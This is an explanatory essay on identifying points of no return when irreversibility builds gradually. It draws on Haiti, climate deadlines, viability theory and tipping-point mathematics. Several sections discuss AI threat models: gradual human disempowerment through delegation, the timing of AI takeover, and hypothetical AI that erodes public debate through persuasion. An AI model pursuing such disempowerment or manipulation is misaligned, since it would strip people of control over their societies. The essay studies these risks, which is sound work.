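# Detecting an approaching point of no return when irreversibility accumulates gradually

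## How gradual change can end the ability to turn back

Some changes are easy to undo at first and impossible to undo later. The point of no return is roughly the last moment at which someone can still reverse the change. It is easy to identify when a single event makes the difference, as when the last breeding pair of a species dies. It is much harder to find when a change builds up through small steps, any one of which people could have reversed. Ecologists face this difficulty with lakes and fisheries, and climate scientists face it with ice sheets. More recently, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to study it, and several of them expect people to lose control of their societies to AI gradually, with no moment of takeover. All of these researchers want to know whether anyone can identify the point of no return before it has passed.

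Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, first describe a city that slowly falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt officers and gain a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet. Each success leaves the city less able to resist the next, so the criminals never have to beat the police in open battle. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt call this a disempowerment spiral, a feedback loop in which a threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to that threat. HIV does this to the immune system, and cults do it to members by cutting them off from friends who might have helped them leave.

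They want to explain why people don't simply stop something once it gets bad enough. They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what would help), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination (doing it together). Infiltrators who tamper with an intelligence service's information damage its reasoning. A bombardment that destroys every chip factory damages implementation, and political polarisation damages coordination by eroding trust. Some events, such as the loss of telecommunications, damage all three at once. The harm also tends to extend beyond the original threat. HIV patients die mostly of infections that a healthy body would fight off, and a weakened city likewise becomes vulnerable to unrelated problems.

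Haiti is nearly a textbook case of gradual change ending the ability to turn back. In *Speech of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General for Haiti*, Salvador (2025) warned the UN Security Council in April 2025 that the country was approaching a point of no return. Armed gangs had attacked Kenscoff, on the last road out of the capital that they did not fully control. They had also seized the town of Mirebalais and freed more than 500 prisoners, in the fifth prison break in less than a year. Caribbean National Weekly, covering the same meeting, reported that gangs controlled 85% of Port-au-Prince. Implementation was failing because the police could not cope, even with help from the army and a multinational mission. Coordination was failing too, because the security forces lacked a unified command and some politicians were exploiting the insecurity to challenge the authorities. Reasoning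 was not the main problem, since the threat from the gangs was obvious to everyone.

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt claim that people usually cannot pinpoint when a spiral reaches its critical threshold, the stage after which the actor can no longer get the threat under control. They also claim that this threshold typically comes well before the worst state. A country at war crosses it when it loses too much industry to make weapons, long before any surrender, and a cult member crosses it when they become too isolated to leave. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt support both claims with examples but no data, and they attach an important condition: recovery becomes impossible "at least without outside intervention".

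In Haiti, whether the country could still turn back depended largely on whether its government had outside help. Salvador told the Council that nothing the Haitian government did alone would be enough. Acting alone, the government had already passed the point of no return, but with foreign troops and money it may still have been able to turn back. Nineteen months later, *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (Mendoza, 2026) reported that gangs still held large areas of the capital and that the UN had logged 1,167 killings in three months, while a new Gang Suppression Force was deploying. Those facts don't establish whether Haiti has passed its point of no return.

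In the discussion of the post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one commenter objected that institutions do respond once a threat begins to hurt them. Few people took airport security seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commenter argued, and afterwards the US government, if anything, overreacted. This commenter worried more about a threat that destroys the defences all at once. The example is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the attacks left most of the agencies that responded to them intact, whereas a spiral weakens the agencies themselves. Another commenter's point is harder to answer. An organisation often can't tell whether it can still do something except by trying, so it may discover that it has lost a capacity only when it needs it, after the threshold has passed.

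### State, driver, feedback and stable state

The *state* of a system is its condition at a given time, usually summarised by one or two quantities, such as the clarity of a lake's water. A *driver* is a slowly changing outside condition that pushes the state, such as the nutrients that run into the lake from farmland. Ecologists and climate scientists share some of these terms with physicists, and *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) begins its review of such changes with a cooling piece of metal. Temperature is the driver, and the state is the metal's overall magnetisation, which appears below a critical temperature.

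*Feedback* occurs when a change in a system's state has effects that act back on that change. Reinforcing (or "positive") feedback enlarges the change. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) gives the example of a poverty trap, in which income, education or disease keeps people poor despite development efforts. Balancing (or "negative") feedback shrinks the change, as when predators multiply until prey becomes scarce and predator numbers fall. A *stable state* is one in which balancing feedback is stronger than reinforcing feedback, so the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

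One measure of a system's resilience is the largest disturbance from which it can still return. According to *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026), when resilience is high, only a powerful shock such as a large wildfire or an armed conflict will push the system into another state. Gradual change, such as habitat loss or growing inequality, reduces resilience until a shock that the system would once have absorbed can do the same. Most of the explanation for the shift then lies in the earlier loss of resilience rather than in the last shock.

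The word "point" is a simplification. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* warns that it assumes only one quantity matters. Random variation can also blur the moment when the change happens.

### Why the question arises for AI

With AI, the slow change is in delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how delegation could reinforce itself. A firm that lets AI guide its decisions outpaces one that doesn't, so its competitors follow. Once AI sets the pace of business, keeping up takes more AI. People who no longer do the work lose the skills they would need to take it back, and eventually switching the systems off becomes as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. People lose control through a series of small, sensible decisions that save time or money, without ever deciding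 to give it up. Here, delegation is the state, the growing ability of AI is the driver, and the loss of skill is one of the reinforcing feedbacks.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to whole societies. Raymond Douglas, who signed the post on spirals as Raymond D, co-wrote the paper, so the two accounts are not independent. Gradual disempowerment is the paper's hypothesis that humans lose influence over their societies through many small handovers to AI, without any takeover event. Economies and states now serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. A state that depends on taxes from wages and recruits soldiers from its citizens has to keep those citizens reasonably content, whatever its rulers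 would prefer.

AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens people's influence over the economy, politics and culture. Losses in one area then spread to the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural changes alter how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect this process to end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and they call finding the thresholds along the way a research priority.

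People may not experience any of this as a loss. Someone who types one line and gets back a research report feels more capable, as a commenter remarked in the LessWrong discussion, even though they have done less of the work. If that is right, reasoning may be among the first capacities people lose, and they would have trouble noticing a problem that was obvious to everyone in Haiti.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writing on AI catastrophe assumes a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Forged media have wrecked public debate, hackers get in through household devices, surveillance has eroded trust,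 and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from them, but in this one, already unstable markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in an obvious crash. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger, and society might keep functioning throughout. This difference matters for detection because a crash at least reveals, though too late, that resilience had been lost.

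Critical thresholds are central to Kasirzadeh's account, but she leaves evaluating them to other work. She says this work would draw on expert consensus and continual monitoring, among other things, and lists as an open question which early-warning signals would show that balancing feedback is about to stop stabilising the system. She answers the objection that the process is too complex to predict by arguing that recognising the complexity allows better-targeted monitoring. This establishes a need for monitoring but does not show that it would work.

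Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) names the threshold the "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, rebuilding human expertise would take so much investment that institutions could no longer justify it over simply using the AI. Its position would depend on how fast AI advances, how deeply institutions delegate to it, and how the loss of capacity is distributed across them. Where it lies for any major system also remains a question for research.

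### The objection that societies push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both include feedback that reinforces the slide but none that hinders it, because they depict the public as watching while technology acts. History gives little support for this picture. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Film and television writers have already used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI.

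People also act on what they believe a technology will do to them, so resistance can begin before the harm does. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. He also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls deployment, so a worldwide loss of human influence would have to happen under very different institutions.

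Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues seems to have published a reply. Part of the criticism goes too far, because Kasirzadeh does allow for balancing feedback. Her sketch of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she expects society's ability to correct itself to diminish as the harms accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička notes, assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would suppress a revolution, and he is right that they do little to defend this assumption.

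But his own examples also support the opposite view. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks, and that a gradual slide might run for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The main question is therefore whether resistance weakens faster than the harms that provoke it grow. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the opposite concern, that Kulveit and colleagues take for granted that today's societies can still recognise when their institutions have stopped serving them, and can act on it. If that ability has already decayed, the starting position is worse than they suppose.

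### Whether the point exists and whether anyone can see it coming

Much of this literature conflates the question of whether a change made of small steps has a point of no return with the question of whether anyone can detect that point before reaching it. The sorites argument, an old philosophical puzzle, gives a reason to doubt that the point exists. If one more small step never makes a reversible situation irreversible, then it seems that no number of steps can. But even someone who solved the puzzle and proved that the point exists would still not know how to detect it in time.

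A materials science example in the review by Krueger and colleagues shows that whether a threshold exists is a separate question from whether warning signs precede it. A bundle of fibres carries a slowly growing load. When a fibre snaps, the remaining ones take over its share, and some of them may snap in turn. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle, with no earlier cascade to warn of the threshold. If their strengths vary widely, damage can accumulate little by little, without a single catastrophic threshold. If their strengths vary moderately, the cascades grow larger as collapse approaches, so an observer who recorded their sizes would have some notice.

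Nobody yet knows which of these bundles human reliance on AI resembles. If adoption is as uneven as Jedlička expects, some countries and professions would hold out much longer than others, which suggests a wide spread of strengths. The competition that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would narrow the spread by driving firms everywhere to depend on AI at about the same time.

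## What a point of no return is

### How a navigator finds it

The phrase comes from air navigation. On a long flight over water, the point of no return is the moment after which an aeroplane no longer has enough fuel to fly back to the airfield it left, and a navigator can calculate it with a few lines of algebra.

Call the endurance E (the number of hours the fuel will last), the speed over the ground on the way out O, and the speed on the way home H. After t hours the aeroplane has travelled O × t kilometres, and covering that distance in the other direction takes O × t / H hours. The pilot can still get home as long as the hours out and the hours back add up to no more than E. At the limit, t + O × t / H = E, which rearranges to

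t = E × H / (O + H).

Suppose the aeroplane carries 10 hours of fuel and flies out at 500 km/h with the wind behind it, but would return at only 400 km/h. The point of no return comes after 10 × 400 / 900 = 4.44 hours, at a distance of 2,222 km. The remaining 5.56 hours of fuel are exactly enough to fly back at the slower speed.

Passengers would notice no change at that moment. The fuel gauge has been falling steadily since take-off and now reads 56%. The point of no return exists because the fuel needed to get home rises as the fuel in the tank falls, and at 4.44 hours the two are equal. A gradual change can therefore have a sharp point of no return. The pilot can calculate that point before take-off from the aircraft's endurance and a wind forecast.

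The point of no return also depends on how much fuel the pilot wants in reserve, where the pilot is willing to land, and the wind. A pilot who wants to land with an hour's fuel left has 9 hours to plan with instead of 10, so the point comes earlier, at 4 hours and 2,000 km. If the pilot is willing to land at a runway on an island 1,000 km from home, the point comes later, at 5.56 hours. If the headwind is stronger than forecast and the aeroplane can make only 350 km/h on the way home, the point is at 4.12 hours. A pilot who trusted the forecast and turned round at 4.44 hours would run out of fuel nearly 280 km short of home.

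### The five things to specify

More generally, a point of no return is the last moment at which a given actor, with given means, time and acceptable cost, can still bring a system back to an acceptable state. Anyone who wants to put a date on it must therefore specify the actor, the means, the acceptable states, the time allowed, and the cost or chance of failure the actor will tolerate.

A hospital that has let AI read its X-rays for several years might, if it gets no outside help, pass its point of no return when its last radiologist who can work without the AI retires. The point comes later for a national health service, which could still send someone from another city. It also depends on the time available. With ten years the hospital could train new radiologists, but it couldn't if the AI's supplier went bankrupt next month. It depends, too, on whether going back means reading as many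 X-rays as the AI reads now or only as many as the staff used to read, and on how many missed tumours the hospital would accept during the changeover. Each answer gives a different date for the same hospital and the same AI.

Whether Haiti had passed a point of no return depends on which actors are considered, because its government could not recover alone but might have recovered with foreign help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues more generally that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. One group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. A group can also lose control of something minor while keeping control of what it cares about most.

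An actor's means should include only what it could feasibly do, given what it knows or could learn in time. In one sense, people could always solve the problem of dangerous AI tomorrow by typing the code of a perfectly safe system, but nobody knows what to type. If the definition counted such possibilities, nothing would ever qualify as a point of no return. "Feasible" is vague, and the sorites argument depends on that vagueness.

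Cost is the most awkward of the five to apply to AI. People might remain physically able to switch a system off and still refuse, because hospitals, banks and armies would stop working. That refusal is a point of no return only if it can't change. Political will changes, and a government that won't accept the disruption this year may accept it after a disaster. A refusal becomes permanent only when the disruption would be greater than the actor would ever accept, or when nobody is left who could decide to accept it.

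A point of no return does not require a tipping point, which is the value of a driver at which a system's present stable state disappears or loses stability. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) separates the two ideas for the climate. It defines a "tipping level" as the amount of climate forcing (the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the Earth's temperature) that will cause a certain consequence if it lasts long enough. A point of no return is a state of the climate from which that consequence will follow even if people reduce the forcing. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, people can exceed the tipping level for a while and still avoid the consequence if they reduce the forcing before irreversible change begins. The tipping level is much easier to estimate, because the Earth's distant past shows how the climate eventually responded to known forcings, whereas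 the point of no return depends on how the climate changes in the meantime.

### The mathematical version

In the navigator's problem, only fuel runs out. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin, generalizes the same calculation to systems in which many quantities interact. The state of the system, x, changes according to the rule dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the action the actor chooses from a set U of available actions. K is the set of acceptable states.

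*The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* begins from two questions that an actor might ask. If the system is in K, can I keep it there? If it is outside, can I get it back? The answers are two sets of states, which *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines as follows:

- The viability kernel of K, written Viab(K), contains every state in K from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K for ever.
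- The capture basin of a target set C, written Capt(C), contains every state from which at least one course of action brings the system into C in a finite time.

Returning to K is of little use if the system immediately leaves again, so the sensible target is Viab(K), the part of K from which the actor can keep the system in K. The states from which recovery is possible form the set Capt(Viab(K)), and the point of no return is the moment the system's path leaves that set.

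The aeroplane fits this description. Its state is its distance from home and the hours of fuel left, and the target is to be parked at home, where it can stay indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the hours of fuel left are at least the distance divided by 400. After t hours on the way out, the fuel left is 10 − t and the distance is 500t, so the aeroplane leaves the recoverable states when 10 − t = 500t / 400, which again gives 4.44 hours.

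This definition also explains why there is no return. Suppose that a system outside the recoverable set could get back into it through some action available to the actor. The actor could take that action first and then carry out the rescue that is possible from inside the set. But in that case the original state was recoverable too, so it was never outside. Once the system has left, only something missing from the description can bring it back: outside help, luck, or means that the actor did not previously have. (If there is a deadline, the argument also needs the clock to keep running through both stages.)

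In the interior of a viability kernel, any action keeps the system acceptable for the moment, according to *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021). On the boundary only some actions still work, and outside it even the most severe measure fails. An actor deep inside the kernel can therefore be careless for a long time without suffering for it, and learns nothing about where the boundary is. In the paper's worked example, part of the boundary is the path the system follows under the most severe measure. This gives a practical way to find a point of no return, which is to take the strongest response the actor could make and ask how late it could start and still succeed.

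Computing the whole kernel is generally difficult, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) acknowledges, but we can bound it from inside and outside. Any region in which a known policy keeps the system acceptable forever lies inside the kernel. For the outer bound, we can compute the states from which the system can stay acceptable for ten steps, then twenty, and so on. These sets can only shrink as the number of steps grows, and a state missing from any of these sets is outside the kernel. An actor may therefore be able to prove that it is still in time, or that it is too late, without knowing exactly where the boundary lies. Between the two bounds there may be a wide band of states for which nobody can prove either.

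### The date when influence over AI runs out

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, brought the idea into discussions of AI risk. People who expected AI to take over the world were planning their careers around the date of the takeover. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that they should plan instead around the date when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much, which could come years earlier. Someone who spends five years on a doctorate to work on AI safety will have wasted the effort if that point comes after four.

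Kokotajlo gave three examples in which no AI rules anything, yet it may already be too late. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In the second, much weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI has become good at little except persuasion, and public debate is so poisoned that no government will take the danger seriously. The second example is the closest to gradual disempowerment, since it needs no powerful AI and no hostile act. Similarly, Chin and colleagues conclude from their definition of control that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts the things people rely on to get what they want.

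The most substantial criticism came from a commenter under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, who accepted that the time to prevent an outcome comes before the outcome, but objected to treating the point of no return as a feature of the world rather than of somebody's plan. For example, if a 1 kg ball is falling, when it becomes too late to stop it from hitting the ground depends on what will be used to stop it. If the only tool is a net, it depends on how strong the net is.

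The commenter measured the net's strength as a force, but the calculation works only with momentum, which is mass times speed. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can hold 19.6 units will catch the ball during the first two seconds and tear after that, while a net twice as strong will catch it during the first four. If the ball hits the ground after three seconds, there is no point of no return with the stronger net before it lands. The commenter concluded from this that nobody can use the date of the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net.

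That is right, but the point of no return is still a matter of fact, even though it is relative to the net. Once someone has named the net, the deadline follows from the ball's mass and gravity. As for the lesson about buying nets, a buyer can simply work out the deadline for each net on sale and then choose.

The commenter also raised an objection that this remedy does not address. They argued that influence over the future is so complicated that there is probably no identifiable point at which it runs out. In this view, people lost a little when OpenAI was founded, a little in 1960 when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Historians could date an AI takeover, but the loss of influence would be spread over all these events and many more.

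An aeroplane's fuel also drains away gradually, but its point of no return is sharp because it either reaches the runway or doesn't. Kokotajlo defines the point as when people lose the ability to reduce the risk "significantly", and nobody has said how much reduction that is. If he had defined it as when the best available plan has less than, say, a one-in-ten chance of preventing a takeover, there would be a definite answer even though the loss is gradual. The commenter's doubts are strongest about estimating that chance, which would still be very hard because nobody has an equation for political influence.

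Kokotajlo agreed with the argument about the falling ball and said he had never thought otherwise. His post had tied the point of no return to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now and might later have drastically less. He answered the further objection only in part. The post had mentioned that control might fade over several years, or might already have been fading for years, but the commenter thought it treated this as an afterthought. When the commenter suggested that pessimists should place most of the loss in the past, Kokotajlo replied that his definition ruled this out because it measured loss against the influence people have now, however much more they once had. By that definition, the point comes when most of their present influence is gone.

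This makes sense for someone deciding what to do next, since they can't use influence that is already gone, but it has a serious flaw as a way of monitoring a slow decline. Suppose that people's influence halves every five years, and that the point of no return comes when they have lost nine-tenths of what they have now. A calculation made in 2020 would place that point in 2037, about 17 years ahead. A calculation made in 2030, starting from the influence that remains, would place it in 2047. The estimate would always be about 17 years away, however little influence people had left. Anyone who wants to detect a gradual loss therefore has to use a fixed standard, either a share of the influence people had in a given year or something they must still be able to do.

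### A last year for climate action

Climate scientists have calculated such dates by specifying all five parts of the definition. In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) took the method from viability theory and added probability. They count a state as acceptable if the Earth's average temperature is below a limit. Because the climate fluctuates, they require only a minimum probability, such as 90%, of staying below it. The point of no return is the first year in which even the steepest cut in greenhouse gases that they regard as available would come too late to meet that requirement.

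The first calculations used a very simple model of the Earth's heat balance, on a path of moderately rising greenhouse gases. The point of no return came in 2071 if people would tolerate no years above the limit, in 2088 if they would tolerate 20, and in 2116 if they would tolerate 50. Demanding more certainty had a similarly large effect. With 20 years allowed, the date was 2127 for a required probability of 80% and 2058 for 99%. All these runs used the same physics and differed only in what counted as acceptable.

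Van Zalinge and colleagues also ran the model with and without a tipping point. The point of no return came in 2088 with the tipping point and in 2095 without it. There was still a point of no return without the tipping point because it takes time to reduce greenhouse gases and for the temperature to respond. On the path with the lowest emissions, neither version had a point of no return.

They then used PlaSim, a more detailed climate model, and required a 90% chance that the temperature in 2100 would be less than 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. When they assumed that people could directly control the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, the deadline fell around 2050. But people actually control emissions, and carbon dioxide stays in the air long after it is emitted. When they assumed instead that emissions would fall by about 4% a year once action started, the deadline came between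 2022 and 2029, depending on how fast emissions had been rising until then. Assuming direct control of carbon dioxide levels had therefore put the deadline roughly 20 to 30 years too late. Van Zalinge and colleagues warn against taking the exact years seriously, because PlaSim is highly simplified and warms too much in response to carbon dioxide.

A year later, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, repeated the exercise with a model fitted to simulations from dozens of global climate models. They described the means in terms closer to politics, as the number of percentage points by which the share of renewable energy rises each year. It stood at 14% in 2015. At 2 points a year, replacing fossil fuels altogether takes 43 years, and at 5 points it takes about 17. For comparison they added an overnight end to fossil emissions, the most extreme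 response that is physically possible. These are the deadlines for starting, if warming is to be below 2 °C in 2100:

| Required chance of success | 2 points a year | 5 points a year | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 67% | 2035 | 2045 | 2051 |
| 90% | 2026 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 95% | 2022 | 2032 | 2038 |

Moving from 2 points a year to 5 delays the deadline by ten years in every row. The overnight switch, which no government could carry out, adds only six more. Tolerated risk matters at least as much as speed, since a 95% chance of success requires starting 13 years earlier than a 67% chance. The stricter target of 1.5 °C moves the deadlines forward by about 17 years. At 2 points a year, the deadline for a 67% chance of meeting that target was 2018, the year the paper appeared, and the deadline for a 90% chance had already passed.

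The deadline also depends on the baseline from which warming is measured. Aengenheyster and colleagues used the late nineteenth century. Using the eighteenth century instead adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far, which makes the deadline for the 1.5 °C target five or six years earlier.

Uncertainty about the climate itself had a fairly small effect on the deadline. When Aengenheyster and colleagues raised and lowered the main parameters of their model by a tenth, the deadline moved by eight years at most, and usually by three or fewer, while the dates in the table span 34 years. This comparison understates the effect of climate uncertainty a little, because a tenth is a modest change and the required chance of success already allows for some of the disagreement between climate models. It still suggests that most of the spread comes from what people are willing and able to do. Climate models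 can't supply that information, so Aengenheyster and colleagues had to assume it, and they also had to assume that emissions would grow by 1% a year until action began. Their dates are based on conditions in 2015, so they are a better guide to the method than to the present deadline.

These deadlines are for starting to act, so the decision has to come earlier. Van Zalinge and colleagues allow for two delays, one between the decision and the first cuts, while institutions and technology catch up, and another before carbon dioxide in the air begins to fall. If a parliament needs five years to pass and enforce a law, its point of no return comes five years before the one in the table.

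### Many points, all of which can move

The table addresses the commenter's complaint about the net by giving a separate deadline for each net. It also means that neither the climate nor society's reliance on AI has a single point of no return. A process has one for each combination of actor, means, acceptable states, time and tolerated cost. Two people who disagree about whether it is too late may agree on all the facts but have different combinations in mind.

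New means of acting can move a point of no return later, even after an actor seems to have passed it. Aengenheyster and colleagues tested this by adding technology to their model that removes large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air towards the end of the century. For a 67% chance of meeting the 2 °C target, with the renewable share of energy growing by 2 percentage points a year, the deadline moved from 2035 to 2042. Across all their cases, it moved by six to ten years. If people delay action because they expect this technology and it doesn't arrive, the earlier deadline still applies.

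An actor's means of reversing a change can also shrink. The climate calculations treat society's ability to cut emissions as fixed, and the navigator treats the fuel tank as sound. In a disempowerment spiral, the change also weakens the actor who needs to reverse it. Suppose the aeroplane's tank leaks, so that 10 hours of fuel will last only 8. The point of no return is then at 3.56 hours, and a pilot who doesn't know about the leak will turn back almost an hour too late, even with correct arithmetic. An organisation makes the same mistake if it judges how long it can go on relying on AI by its staff's current skills, when those skills are steadily declining.

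## Tipping points and delayed collapse

An aeroplane's fuel falls at a steady rate, so a navigator can extrapolate it. Many other systems change little for years under growing pressure and then collapse quickly, and returning the pressure to its earlier level doesn't restore them. The standard mathematical model of this behaviour is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable state merge and disappear.

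### The ball and the valley

A system with two stable states is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The ball's position represents the state of the system. The ball settles on a valley floor and rolls back after a small push. The driver changes the shape of the landscape. As conditions worsen, the ball's valley gets shallower and its floor moves towards the hilltop. When the floor and the hilltop meet, the valley disappears and the ball rolls into the other one.

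One short equation describes all of this:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to illustrate tipping in the Earth system. Here x is the state, r is the driver, and dx/dt is how fast the state changes. The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero, which for r = 0 is at x = 1, 0 and −1. The states at 1 and −1 are valley floors, where a small push dies out, and the state at 0 is the hilltop between them, where a small push grows.

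Lowering r moves the upper valley floor and the hilltop together:

| Driver r | Upper valley floor | Hilltop | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| −0.385 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

At rest, r = x³ − x. For positive x, the lowest value of r is −2√3/9, or about −0.385, at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. If r falls any further, the only remaining equilibrium is in the lower valley, at about x = −1.15. As r falls from 0 to three-quarters of the way to this threshold, the state moves only from 1 to about 0.8, but a tiny step past the threshold drops it by about 1.7. Anyone who extrapolated from the early part of the record would miss the collapse.

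Returning the driver r to −0.385, the value at which the ball fell, does not bring the ball back, because the lower valley is still there. At r = 0 the two valleys are equally deep, and the ball stays in the lower one. It leaves only when r rises above +0.385 and the lower valley disappears. Between −0.385 and +0.385 both states are stable, and the system's history determines which one it is in. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

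Hysteresis makes recovery harder, but not necessarily impossible. Raising r above 0.385 would still restore the upper state. But some drivers have limits that can prevent recovery. The flow of nutrients into a lake, for example, can't fall below zero, so if the water would clear only at a negative value, ending all pollution would not clear it.

### Three routes to tipping

A system can leave a stable state because the state disappears (bifurcation-induced tipping), because random disturbances push the system out (noise-induced tipping), or because the state shifts faster than the system can follow (rate-induced tipping).

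*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) analyses a simplified model in which the Indian summer monsoon can undergo bifurcation-induced tipping. In summer the land warms faster than the ocean, which draws moist wind inland. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. The driver is the share of sunlight that the region reflects, which is now about 0.47 and could rise with pollution haze. Above roughly 0.53, the feedback can no longer sustain itself and the model's monsoon shuts down.

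Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in the driver. Eventually a large random disturbance, or an unlucky run of small ones, pushes the ball over the hill. The average time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the hill, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, a review by Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026). In the equation above, the hill rises only a tenth as far above the valley floor at r = −0.3 as at r = 0. A noisy system will therefore usually tip before its driver reaches the bifurcation. A single shock can also be enough, such as the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and caused a mass extinction. Hastings and colleagues list such shocks separately but allow that they are a special case of noise.

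In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes faster than the system can follow. One example is the "compost bomb" in peaty soil, which gives off heat as microbes break it down. If the climate warms slowly, this heat escapes. If it warms to the same final temperature faster than a critical rate, the soil produces heat faster than it can lose it, and the soil temperature rises uncontrollably.

Suppose r stays at 0, so both valleys keep their full depth, and the whole landscape slides sideways at speed v, with the hill coming up behind the ball. If y is the ball's position relative to the landscape, then dy/dt = −v + y − y³. This is the earlier equation with −v in place of r, so the critical speed is 0.385. Below it, the ball trails a little behind the valley floor but keeps up. Above it, the hill passes under the ball, which ends up in the other valley. Fang and colleagues show a similar effect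 in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. Both of their runs have the same starting and ending conditions, but the model keeps up when the rate of change is 0.16 and tips when it is 0.18.

Real systems rarely follow one route alone, and Hastings and colleagues expect most actual cases to combine several.

### Crossing a tipping point and coming back

A system that has crossed a tipping point may still be recoverable. Suppose the driver in the equation drops suddenly from 0 to −0.395, just past the bifurcation. The upper valley disappears, but the ground there is still almost level, so the ball crosses it slowly. The ball takes about 23 time units to move from 1 to −1, and it spends nearly 18 of them between 0.75 and 0.4. In the intact valley, it would reverse most of a small displacement within one time unit.

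During this slow passage, restoring the driver brings back the valley and the hill. This rescues the system if the ball has not yet passed the place where the hilltop reappears. Restoring r to 0 puts the hilltop at 0, which the ball reaches after about 22 units. An actor who can raise r only to −0.3 has about 20 units, and one who can raise it only to −0.38 has about 15. The tipping point, which the driver passed at the start, is the same for all of them, but the point of no return comes earlier for those who can raise r less.

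If the driver goes four times as far past the bifurcation, the passage takes only about half as long. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber derived a general rule from this. For a driver that rises slowly past a fold and then falls back, the system escapes tipping if the greatest excess, multiplied by the square of the time spent beyond the threshold, stays below a constant that depends on the system. They tested the rule on the monsoon model with four temporary rises in reflectivity:

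| Greatest excess over the threshold | Time above it (model units) | Excess × time² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.64 | Monsoon recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 2.42 | Monsoon recovers |
| 0.027 | 12.7 | 4.35 | Borderline |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 5.31 | Monsoon shuts down |

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, applied the rule to global warming. They write it as

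excess / margin < 16 × (recovery time / time above the threshold)².

The excess is how far warming peaks above the threshold, and the margin is how far below the threshold it finally settles. The recovery time is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance once warming has settled. If a system has a threshold of 4 °C and a recovery time of 50 years, and warming eventually settles at 1.5 °C, the margin is 2.5 °C. A peak of 4.25 °C (an excess of 0.25 °C) is then safe if warming spends less than about 630 years above the threshold, and a peak of 5 °C (an excess of 1 °C) is safe if it spends less than about 316 years there.

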